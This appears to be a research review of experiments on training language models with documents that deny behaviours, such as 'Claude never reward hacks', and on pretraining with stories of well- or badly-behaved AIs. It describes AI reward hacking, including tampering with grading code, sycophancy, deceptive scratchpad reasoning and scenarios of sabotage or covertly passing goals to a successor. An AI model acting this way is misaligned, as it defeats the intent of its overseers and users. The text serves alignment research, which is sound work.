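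They could instead create the baseline by first training the model on conversations in which other chatbots switch between German and English. A handful of examples would probably not be enough. In the reinforcement-learning experiment by Berglund and colleagues, Barracuda had 50 demonstrations of answering in French as well as its descriptions, but before the reward training it responded in French to only 6.1% of English requests for film reviews. The conversations should not name Pangolin, because Meinke and Evans found that descriptions have little influence when examples contradict them.

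A different behaviour may be simpler to test. Many assistants end some of their replies with a question, or use a bulleted list for about half of a certain kind of request. If such a model acted on the denial "Pangolin never ends a reply with a question", its replies would visibly change.

Researchers can also look at a model's probabilities instead of its replies, as Meinke and Evans did. They can then measure a fall in the probability of a German first word from 0.1% to 0.01%, which a sample of ordinary size would not show. But a change that small would make no difference to anyone using the chatbot.

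### An index for the three results

Three rates are enough to describe the outcome: the baseline rate of the behaviour (b), the rate after training on affirmative documents (a), and the rate after training on matching negated documents (n). The model has acted on the denial if n is below b, ignored it if n equals b, and acted as if the documents had affirmed the behaviour if n is above b.

Measured rates are rarely exactly equal, so researchers must choose in advance how small a difference counts as "ignored", such as 5 percentage points. They then compute a 95% confidence interval for n − b. If the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, the model has ignored the description. If the interval extends beyond that margin, the model has enacted the description as a denial when the whole interval is below zero, and as an affirmation when the whole interval is above zero. Any other result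 is inconclusive. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small test is usually inconclusive too.

To compare negated documents with affirmative ones, this report uses an index of its own, which does not come from the literature:

I = (n − b) / (a − b)

The index is the change after training on negated documents divided by the change after training on affirmative documents. If a hypothetical bilingual chatbot answers in German 40% of the time before training and 80% of the time after training on affirmative documents, the denominator is 40 percentage points.

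| Rate after negated documents (n) | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.5 | Enacted as a denial |
| 40% | 0 | Ignored |
| 60% | +0.5 | Enacted as affirmed |

An index of +1 would mean that the negated documents raised the rate to 80%, as the affirmative ones did, so the word "never" made no difference.

The index is misleading when a is close to b. LLaMA-7B answered in German as Pangolin 9% of the time after affirmative descriptions. Suppose its baseline was zero and 3 out of 100 replies were in German after negated descriptions. The index would be +0.33, but a 95% interval for 3 in 100 runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the index could be anything from +0.07 to +0.94. For GPT-3-175B, which never answered in German on the same prompt, a and b would both be zero and the index would be undefined. If affirmative documents lower the rate, the index changes sign and becomes confusing.

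Even with a large gap, the index can have a wide margin of error. In the bilingual case, with 100 questions for each rate and a true index of 0, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 0.34. With 1,000 questions for each rate, it shrinks to about plus or minus 0.11. These intervals account only for chance variation in the replies. Two training runs on the same documents can also produce different models, and asking more questions does not reduce that variation.

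Another drawback of the negative side of the scale is that its lower limit varies. A rate cannot fall below zero, so the lowest possible index is −b / (a − b), which is −1 in the bilingual case. With a baseline of 10% and the same 80% after affirmative documents, a model that obeyed the denial perfectly would score only −0.14. A bilingual model with an index of −0.5 would have followed the denial less well, despite its lower score. Reports should therefore always give the index alongside the three rates used to calculate it.

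### Separating the denial from the mention

The sentence "Pangolin never answers in German" denies a behavior, but it also puts "Pangolin" and "German" side by side. Training on that pairing could by itself make the model more likely to answer in German. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a neutral control, a set of documents that mention Pangolin and German as often as the denials do but make no claim about which language Pangolin uses.

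Suppose that in the bilingual case the rate of German is 40% before training, 65% after neutral documents and 60% after negated ones. Compared with the baseline, the negated documents raised the rate by 20 points, and the index is +0.5. Calling c the rate after neutral documents, the change splits into two parts:

n − b = (c − b) + (n − c)

Exposure to the two words added 25 points and the denial removed 5, so the denial had some effect. Without the neutral control, "never" would seem to have had no effect at all. The description still counts as enacted as affirmed, because that definition concerns what the chatbot ends up doing, and the chatbot speaks more German after training on these documents than before. The remedy depends on the cause, however. Mentioning German less often should help if exposure is the problem, but a model that cannot use "never" at all needs a different wording.

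Subtracting percentages in this way assumes that a 5-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful near 0% and 100%. On the logarithmic scale that Meinke and Evans used, exposure adds about 1.02 nats in this example and the denial removes 0.21. The denial removes nearly the same proportion of the exposure effect on both scales here, but the proportions would differ for rates near 0% or 100%.

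There is some evidence that mere exposure to a word affects what a model later says. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". One text claims that hurricanes are popular gathering places and that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also suggested vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming, and they measure it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over prompts on the same theme. Priming appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, but it was much weaker when the prompt was on a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

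The effect may be smaller for Pangolin. Sun and colleagues could predict the amount of priming from how surprising the keyword was in its text. Priming was clear when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and there was very little priming above that. "German" is not that surprising after "Pangolin never answers in". They also measured the probability of the keyword itself, whereas a reply in German need not contain the word "German". Their results are a good reason to include a neutral control, but are not enough to predict its outcome.

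Psychologists have run a similar comparison on people. Maciuszek, Polak and Sekulak (2019), in *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, played 168 students a two-minute recording about a newly bought house. It described six items as present and six as absent, and left out six others that were on the later test. The recording had 12 versions, so that each item was present for some listeners, absent for others and unmentioned for the rest. A week later, listeners who had heard explicit denials such as "There are no chairs in the house" marked, on average, 2.93 of the six denied items as present, against 2.15 of the unmentioned items and 3.53 of the present ones. Five minutes after the recording, the average for denied items had been 0.88. The index for the one-week results is +0.57, with the unmentioned items as the baseline.

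An earlier paper, *There was not, they did not*, found the same pattern after a week, including for things that a driver did or did not do. These results do not show whether a model would behave similarly, and even for people they have two weaknesses. A score of 2.93 out of six is about what guessing would produce, so the listeners may have forgotten what they had heard about those items. The recordings also had no neutral mentions, such as a remark that the buyer had wondered about a fireplace. Neutral mentions would have directly tested Maciuszek and colleagues' suggestion that people remember the item and forget whether it was affirmed or denied.

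In the same study, half of the listeners heard the absences expressed without "no" or "not", as in "I still need to buy" an item. After a week they marked 2.88 denied items as present on average, almost the same as the other group. A Bayesian calculation on the data from both delays gave a 92% probability that the type of negation made no difference, which is more informative than failing to find a difference. If models behaved the same way, "Pangolin avoids German" would work no better than a sentence with "never".

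Neutral documents are hard to write because they can hint at an answer without stating one. "Pangolin has many users in Germany" doesn't specify the language of Pangolin's replies, but it makes German replies plausible. "A reviewer asked whether Pangolin answers in German" is better, because it contains the whole phrase "answers in German" and leaves the question open. It also suggests that somebody thought Pangolin might answer in German. The denial "Pangolin never answers in German" suggests the same, because people mostly deny things that someone has already considered. Using two or three differently built sets of neutral documents would show how far the result depends on such hints.

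### A full experimental design

A complete experiment would start from one model with a moderate baseline and train separate copies of it, each on one set of documents. The copies trained on the same set make up an arm.

| Arm | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Other chatbots only | "Raccoon replies with the opposite of an adjective" | Shows whether fine-tuning alone changes the reply language |
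| Neutral mention | "A reviewer asked whether Pangolin answers in German" | Measures exposure |
| Affirmation | "Pangolin answers in German" | Gives a |
| Bare denial | "Pangolin never answers in German" | Gives n |
| English only | "Pangolin answers in English" | Comparison for the substitute |
| Denial with a substitute | "Pangolin answers in English, never in German" | Shows what "never in German" adds |
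| Contrary description | "Pangolin avoids German" | Tests a negative meaning without a negative word |
| Prohibition | "Pangolin must not answer in German" | Tests a rule |
| False label | "The following statement is false: Pangolin answers in German" | Tests a warning outside the sentence |

In the reinforcement-learning experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the comparison model was trained without the descriptions of Pangolin, so it belongs in the first row. That comparison suited their purpose, but it cannot show whether an effect comes from mere exposure to the descriptions or from what they assert.

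**Paraphrases.** Repeating a single sentence hardly works, so each arm needs several hundred varied descriptions. These should match across arms in length, number, and how often they mention Pangolin and German. The safest method is to write the affirmative set first and then negate each sentence. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, built thousands of sentence pairs this way for a reading comprehension test, using a program that negates the main verb. They checked every pair by hand because the program produced sentences such as "There isn't no one running". A keyword filter like the one in the original Pangolin experiment would not catch such mistakes.

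If the experiment uses longer synthetic documents, it is most important that they state the claim directly and are consistent with one another. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contained contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude repair one kind of fault at a time. Directness and consistency mattered most for implanting the claim. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited real people and institutions, invented ones or none. The negated documents should therefore state their claim as directly and as often as the affirmative ones do. Even one article in which Pangolin greets a user with "Guten Tag" would weaken the negated set and strengthen the affirmative one.

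**Prompts and scoring.** The models should answer the same questions in several plain-text and chat formats, since accuracy in the earlier experiments depended heavily on the format. Some prompts should name another chatbot, such as Albatross. If German becomes more common for both Albatross and Pangolin, the documents have changed the model's general habits, and the result is weak evidence of what it has learned about Pangolin.

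A scoring rule that is strict when testing an affirmation can be lenient when testing a denial. Berglund and colleagues marked any reply written mostly in capitals as not German, because capitals confused their language detector. This could only lower the score in their experiment, but in a test of "never answers in German" it would count such a reply as consistent with the denial, even if it was in German. Unclear replies therefore need their own category. A single German line in an English answer also breaks a "never", and counting the share of lines in each language, as Marchisio and colleagues did, would record it.

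A separate recall test should ask what the model has learned about Pangolin, in a fresh conversation so that its answer cannot influence its later replies. One question is not enough, because a model that says "no" to everything would appear to know that Pangolin does not speak German. Vrabcová and colleagues gave their models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and counted how often the two answers were opposite, as they should be. Small models often gave the same answer to both. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model gave opposite answers for only 38% of pairs on one set of sentences, while Llama 70B reached 95% on a different set. For Pangolin, the model would mark "Pangolin answers in German" and "Pangolin never answers in German" as true or false. Both statements can be false, but a model trained on either should accept one and reject the other.

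Testing both what a model recalls and how it acts gives more information than testing either alone. If a model correctly recalls that Pangolin does not answer in German, yet answers in German more often than it did before training, it has stored the denial but does not act on it. If it says that Pangolin does answer in German, it probably lost the negation during training.

**Models.** A model that cannot use "never" in its prompt is unlikely to use it after training, so each model should first be tested with the documents in its context window. Base models may do badly on this test for a reason unrelated to training on documents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six base models and their post-trained versions true and false statements, some of them negated. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model.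 Several base models did not use this information when they answered about negated statements, but their post-trained versions did. A base model that gives the wrong answer about Pangolin may therefore still hold the right information, so the experiment should include both the base and post-trained versions of each model.

Each arm needs several training runs with different random seeds. Berglund and colleagues used three runs for their main results and five for the models that went on to reinforcement learning. The denied and affirmed behaviours should also switch between sets of runs. In one set, the documents would deny that Pangolin answers in German and affirm that Narwhal ends its replies with a question, and in the next they would do the reverse. Otherwise a quirk of one name or behaviour could be mistaken for an effect of negation.

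## Documents saying that Claude never games its reward

In early 2025, Hu and colleagues made a comparison much like the one proposed for Pangolin, but with a behaviour that worries AI developers. They trained some copies of their models on documents in which Claude never games its reward, and others on documents in which it often does. They measured how often each copy gamed its reward, which gives the three rates the index needs. They call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

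### Reward hacking

A reward is the score a model receives in reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traces the problem to the designer's objective, which may have an easy solution that earns full marks but goes against what the designer wanted. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its camera.

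A language model rewarded when its code passes tests can game that reward by tampering with the tests. Models sometimes game their reward even when they know the rules. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a study in which AI agents train other models, the agents generally showed that they knew they must not use test data, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max still reward hacked repeatedly on one benchmark.

Hu and colleagues use the term for any action that achieves high reward while violating the intent of a request, so their tests cover flattery and exaggeration as well as cheating on code.

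### The facts behind the documents

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets of documents from short lists of facts. Four facts in each list are parallel.

| Subject | Negated set | Affirmative set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's aim | Fulfils the user's intent above all else | Maximises its reward above all else |
| Claude's conduct | Will "NEVER reward hack" | Will "ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance" |
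| Anthropic's training environments | Completely secure against reward hacking | Vulnerable to reward hacking |
| Most efficient way to maximise reward | Following the user's intent | Reward hacking |

The affirmative list has three more facts, which strengthen the connection between wanting reward and reward hacking. One is that a language model focused on maximising reward will naturally converge on reward hacking. The affirmative set is larger, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million, mainly because of these additions. Each model trained on its set for three epochs.

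Only one fact in the negated list is a bare denial. The fact about Claude's aim gives an alternative, much as "Pangolin answers in English" would. The other two give reasons why Claude would have no opportunity or need to reward hack.

A finished document contains far more than the fact it was written to convey. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes the prompts for a comparable procedure, in which a model receives a fact, lists kinds of document that might refer to it, and then comes up with ideas for each kind. An article written this way about "Claude never reward hacks" will usually have to explain what reward hacking is.

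The documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. Words related to AI and reward hacking are about equally common in the two sets, and much more common than in Wikipedia. The frequency of these words is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups of trained models. The count excludes stop words, which are very common words that usually include "not", so it does not measure how often the documents use negation.

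The appendix lists the facts and links to a folder with the complete sets, but includes no sample document. *consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the folder was not public on 31 January. The post's author wanted to check whether the documents also state that Claude *should* not reward hack. This matters because a prohibition leaves open whether Claude obeys it. The facts in the appendix are all descriptive, but a model writing thousands of articles from them could easily have added some rules.

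### The models and the tests

Hu and colleagues used pretrained models of several sizes, including S, L and XL, from an internal series, and a separate base model of Claude Haiku. None had gone through post-training. To get usable answers, the researchers put sample conversations in the prompt. These samples contained no reward hacking or reasoning about reward.

The main test uses model-generated tasks in which the model being tested has to work on some files and has a reason to cut corners. In one, it has to write a persuasive review of the "XYZ Phone" that emphasises the phone's strengths. In another, it has to list possible donors to a political campaign and is told that only the number and wealth of the people listed will count. Another model judges each response against a criterion for reward hacking written for that task, such as whether the phone review plays down reported faults.

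Some criteria are vague, such as whether a description of an artwork uses "overly complex or pretentious language". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a well-behaved model may sometimes meet such a criterion. A model that never reward hacks could therefore score above 0%.

The second test measures political sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear about politics. A user gives personal background, for instance that he is a 37-year-old liberal politician, and asks the model to choose between two political statements. The researchers measure the probability that the model assigns to each statement.

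In the third test, the model solves simple Python problems and can see the code that will grade its answer. Comments in that code explain a flaw that lets a submission replace the test with one that always passes. The researchers look for attempts to do this and run the code to see which succeed.

In all three tests, the model is prompted to think in a scratchpad before answering and is told that the scratchpad is hidden from oversight. A model could therefore write "Claude never reward hacks" in the scratchpad and then act on it. That would put the description in the context window, which Berglund and colleagues took care to avoid with Pangolin.

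### Less reward hacking and more reasoning about reward

On the model-generated tasks, Hu and colleagues also used a classifier to search the scratchpads for reward-seeking reasoning, where the model treats a high reward as its goal. The table shows both measures for the two most capable models. The last column gives the index (the change after negated documents divided by the change after affirmative ones), which is not from the original study.

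| Model and measure | Before | After affirmative set | After negated set | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% | −0.27 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% | −0.39 |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% | +0.25 |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% | +0.05 |

Both models reward hacked less after training on documents saying that Claude never does it, which is the direction expected if they acted on the denial. Each model's rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, between a quarter and a third of the way to zero. A fall to zero would have given an index of −1.07 for XL and −1.32 for Haiku.

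The 5-point margin suggested earlier for "ignored" would be far too wide for baselines this low. Even if the XL model stopped gaming its reward entirely, its rate would fall by only 4.7 points, which would count as no effect. A margin of about half a point would make more sense, but a test that precise needs a great many responses.

The affirmative documents had the larger effect, but this does not necessarily mean that the models had trouble with "never". At a baseline of 4.7%, learning that a response contains reward hacking provides 4.4 bits of information, while learning that it does not provides only 0.07 bits. On the logarithmic scale that Meinke and Evans used, the affirmative documents moved the XL model by 0.71 nats and the negated ones by 0.31 nats in the opposite direction. For Haiku, the shifts were 0.60 and 0.36 nats. Measured this way, the negated documents had about half the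 effect of the affirmative ones.

After training on the negated documents, the XL model reward hacked less but reasoned about getting a high reward more than four times as often as before. Hu and colleagues inspected the transcripts and concluded that this increase was real.

They think the positive index for reasoning comes from the fourth fact in the list. Some of the negated documents discuss maximising reward, because they argue that following the user's intent is the best way to do it. A model that learned this could think about its reward and then do exactly what the user wanted. This would be consistent with the documents, which deny that Claude reward hacks but also present reward as something an agent can sensibly pursue. If this explanation is right, the positive index does not come from the model missing the word "never", because the documents applied that word to reward hacking,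 not to thinking about reward.

Exposure to the topic could also have contributed, since a model trained on millions of words about reward may mention it more readily. But Haiku was trained on the same documents, and its rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. After training on the affirmative documents, reward-seeking reasoning increased more in larger models, so size may explain the difference between XL and Haiku, though two models are too few to tell.

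### Whether "never" caused the fall

A model could have reward hacked less without using the denial. If it learned only that Claude aims to fulfil the user's intent, it would have a reason to write an honest phone review. The affirmative documents instead say that Claude aims to maximise its reward. The whole gap between 3.5% and 9.1% could therefore come from positive statements about Claude's aims, even if the words "NEVER" and "ALWAYS" had no effect.

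Training on the documents also made the models less capable. Their Python functions passed fewer tests, and they ended later reinforcement learning with lower scores than models that had not been trained on the documents. A weaker model might miss some opportunities to reward hack. This cannot explain why the rate rose after training on the affirmative documents, but any such training may lower the rate a little, and the affirmative claims may have raised it by more.

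If merely reading about reward hacking makes a model more likely to do it, the denial's own effect is larger than the measured 1.2 points, because exposure offsets part of it. The study has no neutral documents, so it can't measure the effect of exposure.

The published list of facts would make a follow-up fairly easy to design. One group of models could be trained on documents that say only that Claude aims to fulfil the user's intent and never mention reward hacking. A second group could be trained on documents that say only that Claude never reward hacks, without giving an aim or reasons, and a third on neutral documents. If reward hacking fell as much in the first group as in the original experiment, the denial would be unnecessary for that reduction.

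### Exceptions and uncertainty

The S model was an exception to this pattern, as its reward hacking did not fall after training on the negated documents. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak for the test, since 10–15% of its responses were unrelated to the request or strayed from it, both before and after training. After training, the model also often recited facts from the documents in its scratchpads, and the classifier mislabeled these as reward-seeking reasoning about the task.

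The L model's rate fell after the negated documents, as expected, but did not rise after the affirmative ones, and Hu and colleagues do not know why. The index can't be used for this model because its denominator is the rise after the affirmative documents.

The study's error bars are 68% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error in each direction. Nearly a third of such intervals miss the true value, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. By the usual standards, distinguishing a rate of 3.5% from one of 4.7% takes about 4,300 responses from each model. The rate fell in every model except S, which is somewhat reassuring. If the researchers calculated the intervals by resampling responses, as is common, the intervals also leave out chance differences between training runs.

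### The other two tests

For the remaining tests, Hu and colleagues trained Haiku with light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. This taught the model the expected format without otherwise changing its behaviour much. On the model-generated tasks, the results resembled those from the earlier prompt with sample conversations. The affirmative documents also made deceptive behaviour more common, while the negated ones had no effect on it.

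The negated documents reduced political sycophancy in both the answers and the scratchpads, though none of the listed facts is about politics or flattery. The model may have treated flattery as a form of reward hacking, or it may have acted on the more general statement about the user's intent.

The floor problem is extreme in the Python test. The baseline model tried to replace the test in 0.02% of cases, the model trained on affirmative documents in 0.09%, and the model trained on negated documents in 0.01%. Only the model trained on affirmative documents succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. The difference between 0.02% and 0.01% is one attempt in 10,000, so it is not useful evidence that the negated documents reduced attempts.

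Hu and colleagues also measured sycophancy without the scratchpad, so the models had to answer directly. Models trained on the negated documents were still less sycophantic after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies. This is the study's best evidence that models can use such documents without first writing out what they learned from them, although the documents do not explicitly deny sycophancy.

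### What remained after post-training

Hu and colleagues then trained the Haiku models more like a commercial assistant. They used supervised learning, in which a model imitates sample conversations, and reinforcement learning in which a second model scores the replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Both kinds removed most of the harm done by the affirmative documents. Attempts to replace the Python test dropped to zero or within the margin of error of zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one variant of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning had risen from 0.1% to 1.5%.

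Models trained on the negated documents still reward hacked less than the comparison models after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised learning. Neither set of documents had a significant effect on sycophancy after supervised learning on the company's production data. After every other procedure, either the affirmative documents had increased sycophancy or the negated ones had reduced it, with no clear pattern as to which.

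The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more of the documents' effect because the model learns from its own responses, which already reflect the documents, while in supervised learning it imitates text from elsewhere. They applied each procedure separately, but a real assistant usually goes through supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, which would probably remove more of the effect than either procedure alone.

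Reward-seeking reasoning stayed above its near-zero baseline after training on either set of documents, though by less than one percentage point after supervised learning and after reinforcement learning with a hidden scratchpad. Documents saying that an AI system does not do something can therefore have an unintended effect, though here it was very small.

More recent experiments had different results on how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of text about AI systems choosing well, and another on text about systems choosing badly. After training in reasoning, the two models behaved similarly in realistic tests,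 which included coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's later training contained nothing about safety, so it did not reinforce what the good examples taught. The texts also described AI systems in general rather than naming the model, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of a statement such as "Claude never reward hacks".

### When later training rewards the denied behaviour

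The post-training described so far did not deliberately encourage reward hacking. Hu and colleagues also tried post-training that did. They started with models that had been trained on the documents and then only to be helpful, and trained them further on tasks in which a grader accepted reward hacks as well as honest solutions. All of the models then reward hacked more, including those trained on documents saying that Claude never does. Models trained on the affirmative documents also showed much more reward-seeking reasoning than the others, although the helpfulness training had almost eliminated it beforehand.

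Direct rewards evidently outweighed a denial in the documents. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who do not claim that their method would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in training that encourages it. In an informal *research note on negated reward hacking*, documents about hacks increased later hacking even when they carried warnings that they were false, though each group had only two runs.

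Training documents can also change what a model says without controlling what it learns from later training. Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as framing a colleague for an offence. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by changing what a model believed about reward hacking. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents, totalling about 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find flaws. One is an invented magazine feature titled "When We Learned to Love the Hack".

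The model trained on these documents repeated their claim in conversation and defended it when challenged. It then learned to reward hack on coding problems with faulty tests, and became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its scores for general misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Reward hacking did not lead to wider misbehaviour when an instruction in the training prompt presented it as acceptable.

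Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to break the link between reward hacking and misalignment, strengthened it, but they did not test this directly. Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, worked as intended, and models that learned to reward hack then expressed those views. Creating a new link appears to be easier than removing an old one. A model trained on "Claude never reward hacks" is also meant to separate two things that the sentence puts together, Claude and reward hacking. But the comparison is loose, because that sentence is about what Claude does, not about whether reward hacking is bad.

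### The volume of text

The experiment used 92 million tokens about whether Claude games its reward, far more than people actually write on the subject. Hu and colleagues chose this amount to make any effect easier to detect, and they regard it as a key limitation.

They also checked the models during training and found that most of the change in reward hacking came within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. Some change was already visible at the first check, after 16 steps or about 14 million tokens. At 59 million tokens, a model has not yet finished one pass through the negated set, so the result does not depend on repetition, and the larger size of the affirmative set probably did not matter much.

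The reply doesn't answer most of the objection. By the conversion in *consider keeping your threat models private*, 59 million tokens are about 44 million words, or 440 books of 100,000 words each. The forum post points out that this is still much more than a small group of people could write about one kind of AI risk. Even 14 million tokens would fill more than a hundred such books.

A set of 59 million tokens also might not have had the same effect. The models were partway through a longer run, and in the affirmative condition both measures peaked at step 64 and then declined. Hu and colleagues think the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each step changes the weights, could explain this pattern. A shorter run with its own schedule might give a different result.

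The concentration of the text may matter more than the amount. Hu and colleagues trained the models on the documents in one block at the end of pretraining, and every document supported the same few facts. On the internet, statements about Claude are scattered among text on other subjects and often contradict one another. Hu and colleagues expect that more capable models, which learn more from less text, might show such effects after ordinary pretraining, but their experiment does not test this.

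Smaller sets can change behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in their test scenarios with 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems. In the Pangolin experiments, a few hundred sentences per chatbot were enough for some tasks. The stories showed an AI system behaving well, and the sentences about each chatbot described what it does, so neither case involved plain denials.

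Besides saying that Claude never games its reward, the documents that reduced reward hacking explained what Claude does instead, and why. Those explanations may have caused the reduction, so documents that say only "Claude never does this" may not have the same effect. The result therefore gives only limited support to the forum post's suggestion that publishing more statements that language models do not carry out certain threats might be good for safety.

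## Describing well-behaved AI systems during pretraining

Hu and colleagues trained their models on a single block of documents about Claude after ordinary pretraining had finished. A model usually learns about AI systems from news reports, research papers and novels scattered through its pretraining text. Many of these describe machines that lie to people or seize power. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on such text learns to expect AIs to behave this way, and then does so itself when a developer gives it the role of an AI assistant. Misalignment here means conduct that developers do not want, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown.

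Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and found that it misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then relied on what it had learned about AI systems in general during pretraining. Testing this hypothesis properly requires models that differ only in what their pretraining text contained about AI.

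### Four models trained from scratch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained such models, each with 6.9 billion weights. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training, added 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, along with multiple-choice questions that taught the models the format of the later tests.

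The researchers trained one model on the ordinary text and another on that text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. These documents describe an AI in a dangerous situation, behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

The tests consist of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published texts on AI safety and gave the AI something to gain from the bad option. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the bad option. Tice and colleagues averaged it over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

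The researchers generated documents only for the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios come from a textbook, and no document was specifically about them, so the researchers can use them to check whether a model has learned more than the answers to particular questions.

They also trained versions on the documents only at the end, in a further billion tokens of training after midtraining. Half of those tokens came from invented documents. The table gives the misalignment rates before and after post-training, when the prompt contains no general instruction about how to behave.

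| Text about AI | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Bad conduct, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Bad conduct, at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Good conduct, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Good conduct, at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |

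Documents about good conduct cut the rate from 45% to 9%, with a similar fall in the textbook scenarios. Documents about bad conduct raised it only to 51% when spread through training, and had no effect on the textbook scenarios. They had a much larger effect at the end of training, although the models then saw only about a tenth as many.

These results are some evidence that descriptions don't have to be concentrated in one block to work. In another version, the same 500 million tokens about good conduct were spread through midtraining, making up only 1% of the text, and the misalignment rate still fell to 6.0%. But the documents were much closer to the tests than ordinary writing about AI would be. Including them throughout training also used about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 60 times the size of the set of documents in which Claude never games its reward.

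The starting rate of 45% leaves room to rise or fall, but it is close to the 50% that random guessing would produce, so it is not strong evidence that ordinary web text makes a model prefer bad conduct. The model trained without most of the AI text is better evidence for this hypothesis, since it chose the bad option only 31% of the time.

Even that result provides little evidence about denials. The filter removed any document that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative word such as "manipulates", and it also removed documents containing certain terms about AI. Such a filter would remove both "this robot never manipulates anyone" and "this robot manipulates everyone", so the lower rate comes from removing assertions and denials together.

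Each version of the model was trained only once, at a cost of about $35,000. The published margins of error cover differences between prompts, but not differences that might appear if the researchers repeated the training. This omission matters little for a fall from 45% to 9%, but more for a rise from 45% to 51%.

### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then put the models through the same post-training. They fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, then trained them to prefer the better answer in each of about 270,000 pairs. Both stages included examples of safe behaviour.

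After post-training, the models trained on good conduct still chose the bad option much less often than the ordinary model. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose it 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But post-training also narrowed the differences between models. On the article scenarios, the gap between the two models given the documents at the end of pretraining fell from 73 percentage points to 31.

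The model trained throughout on documents describing bad conduct was *less* misaligned than the ordinary model, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The reduction did not occur when the documents came late in training, so the same descriptions can have opposite effects on the finished model depending on when they are introduced.

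The models trained on documents about good conduct became worse during post-training. Their rate of bad behavior on the article scenarios rose by 4 points for the model trained on the documents throughout, and by 14 points for the one trained on them only at the end. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject, since the safety examples in post-training were mainly about users asking for harmful help, whereas the documents were about AI systems deceiving people or gaining power.

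Further training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the rates roughly unchanged. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Pretraining on descriptions of well-behaved AI systems did not consistently protect against this.

### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

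Choosing between two written options is very different from the real work people use AI systems for. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too small for more realistic tests, so OpenAI's experiment with a model the size of o4-mini is useful. Tice and colleagues had published two sets of documents, and OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents from the first set and another copy on 230,000 from the second, with no other text mixed in. A third copy was not trained on either set.

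All three copies then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and question answering. This stage contained no safety training, so any difference in behavior should come from the documents. The copies scored about equally well on tests of science and competitive programming.

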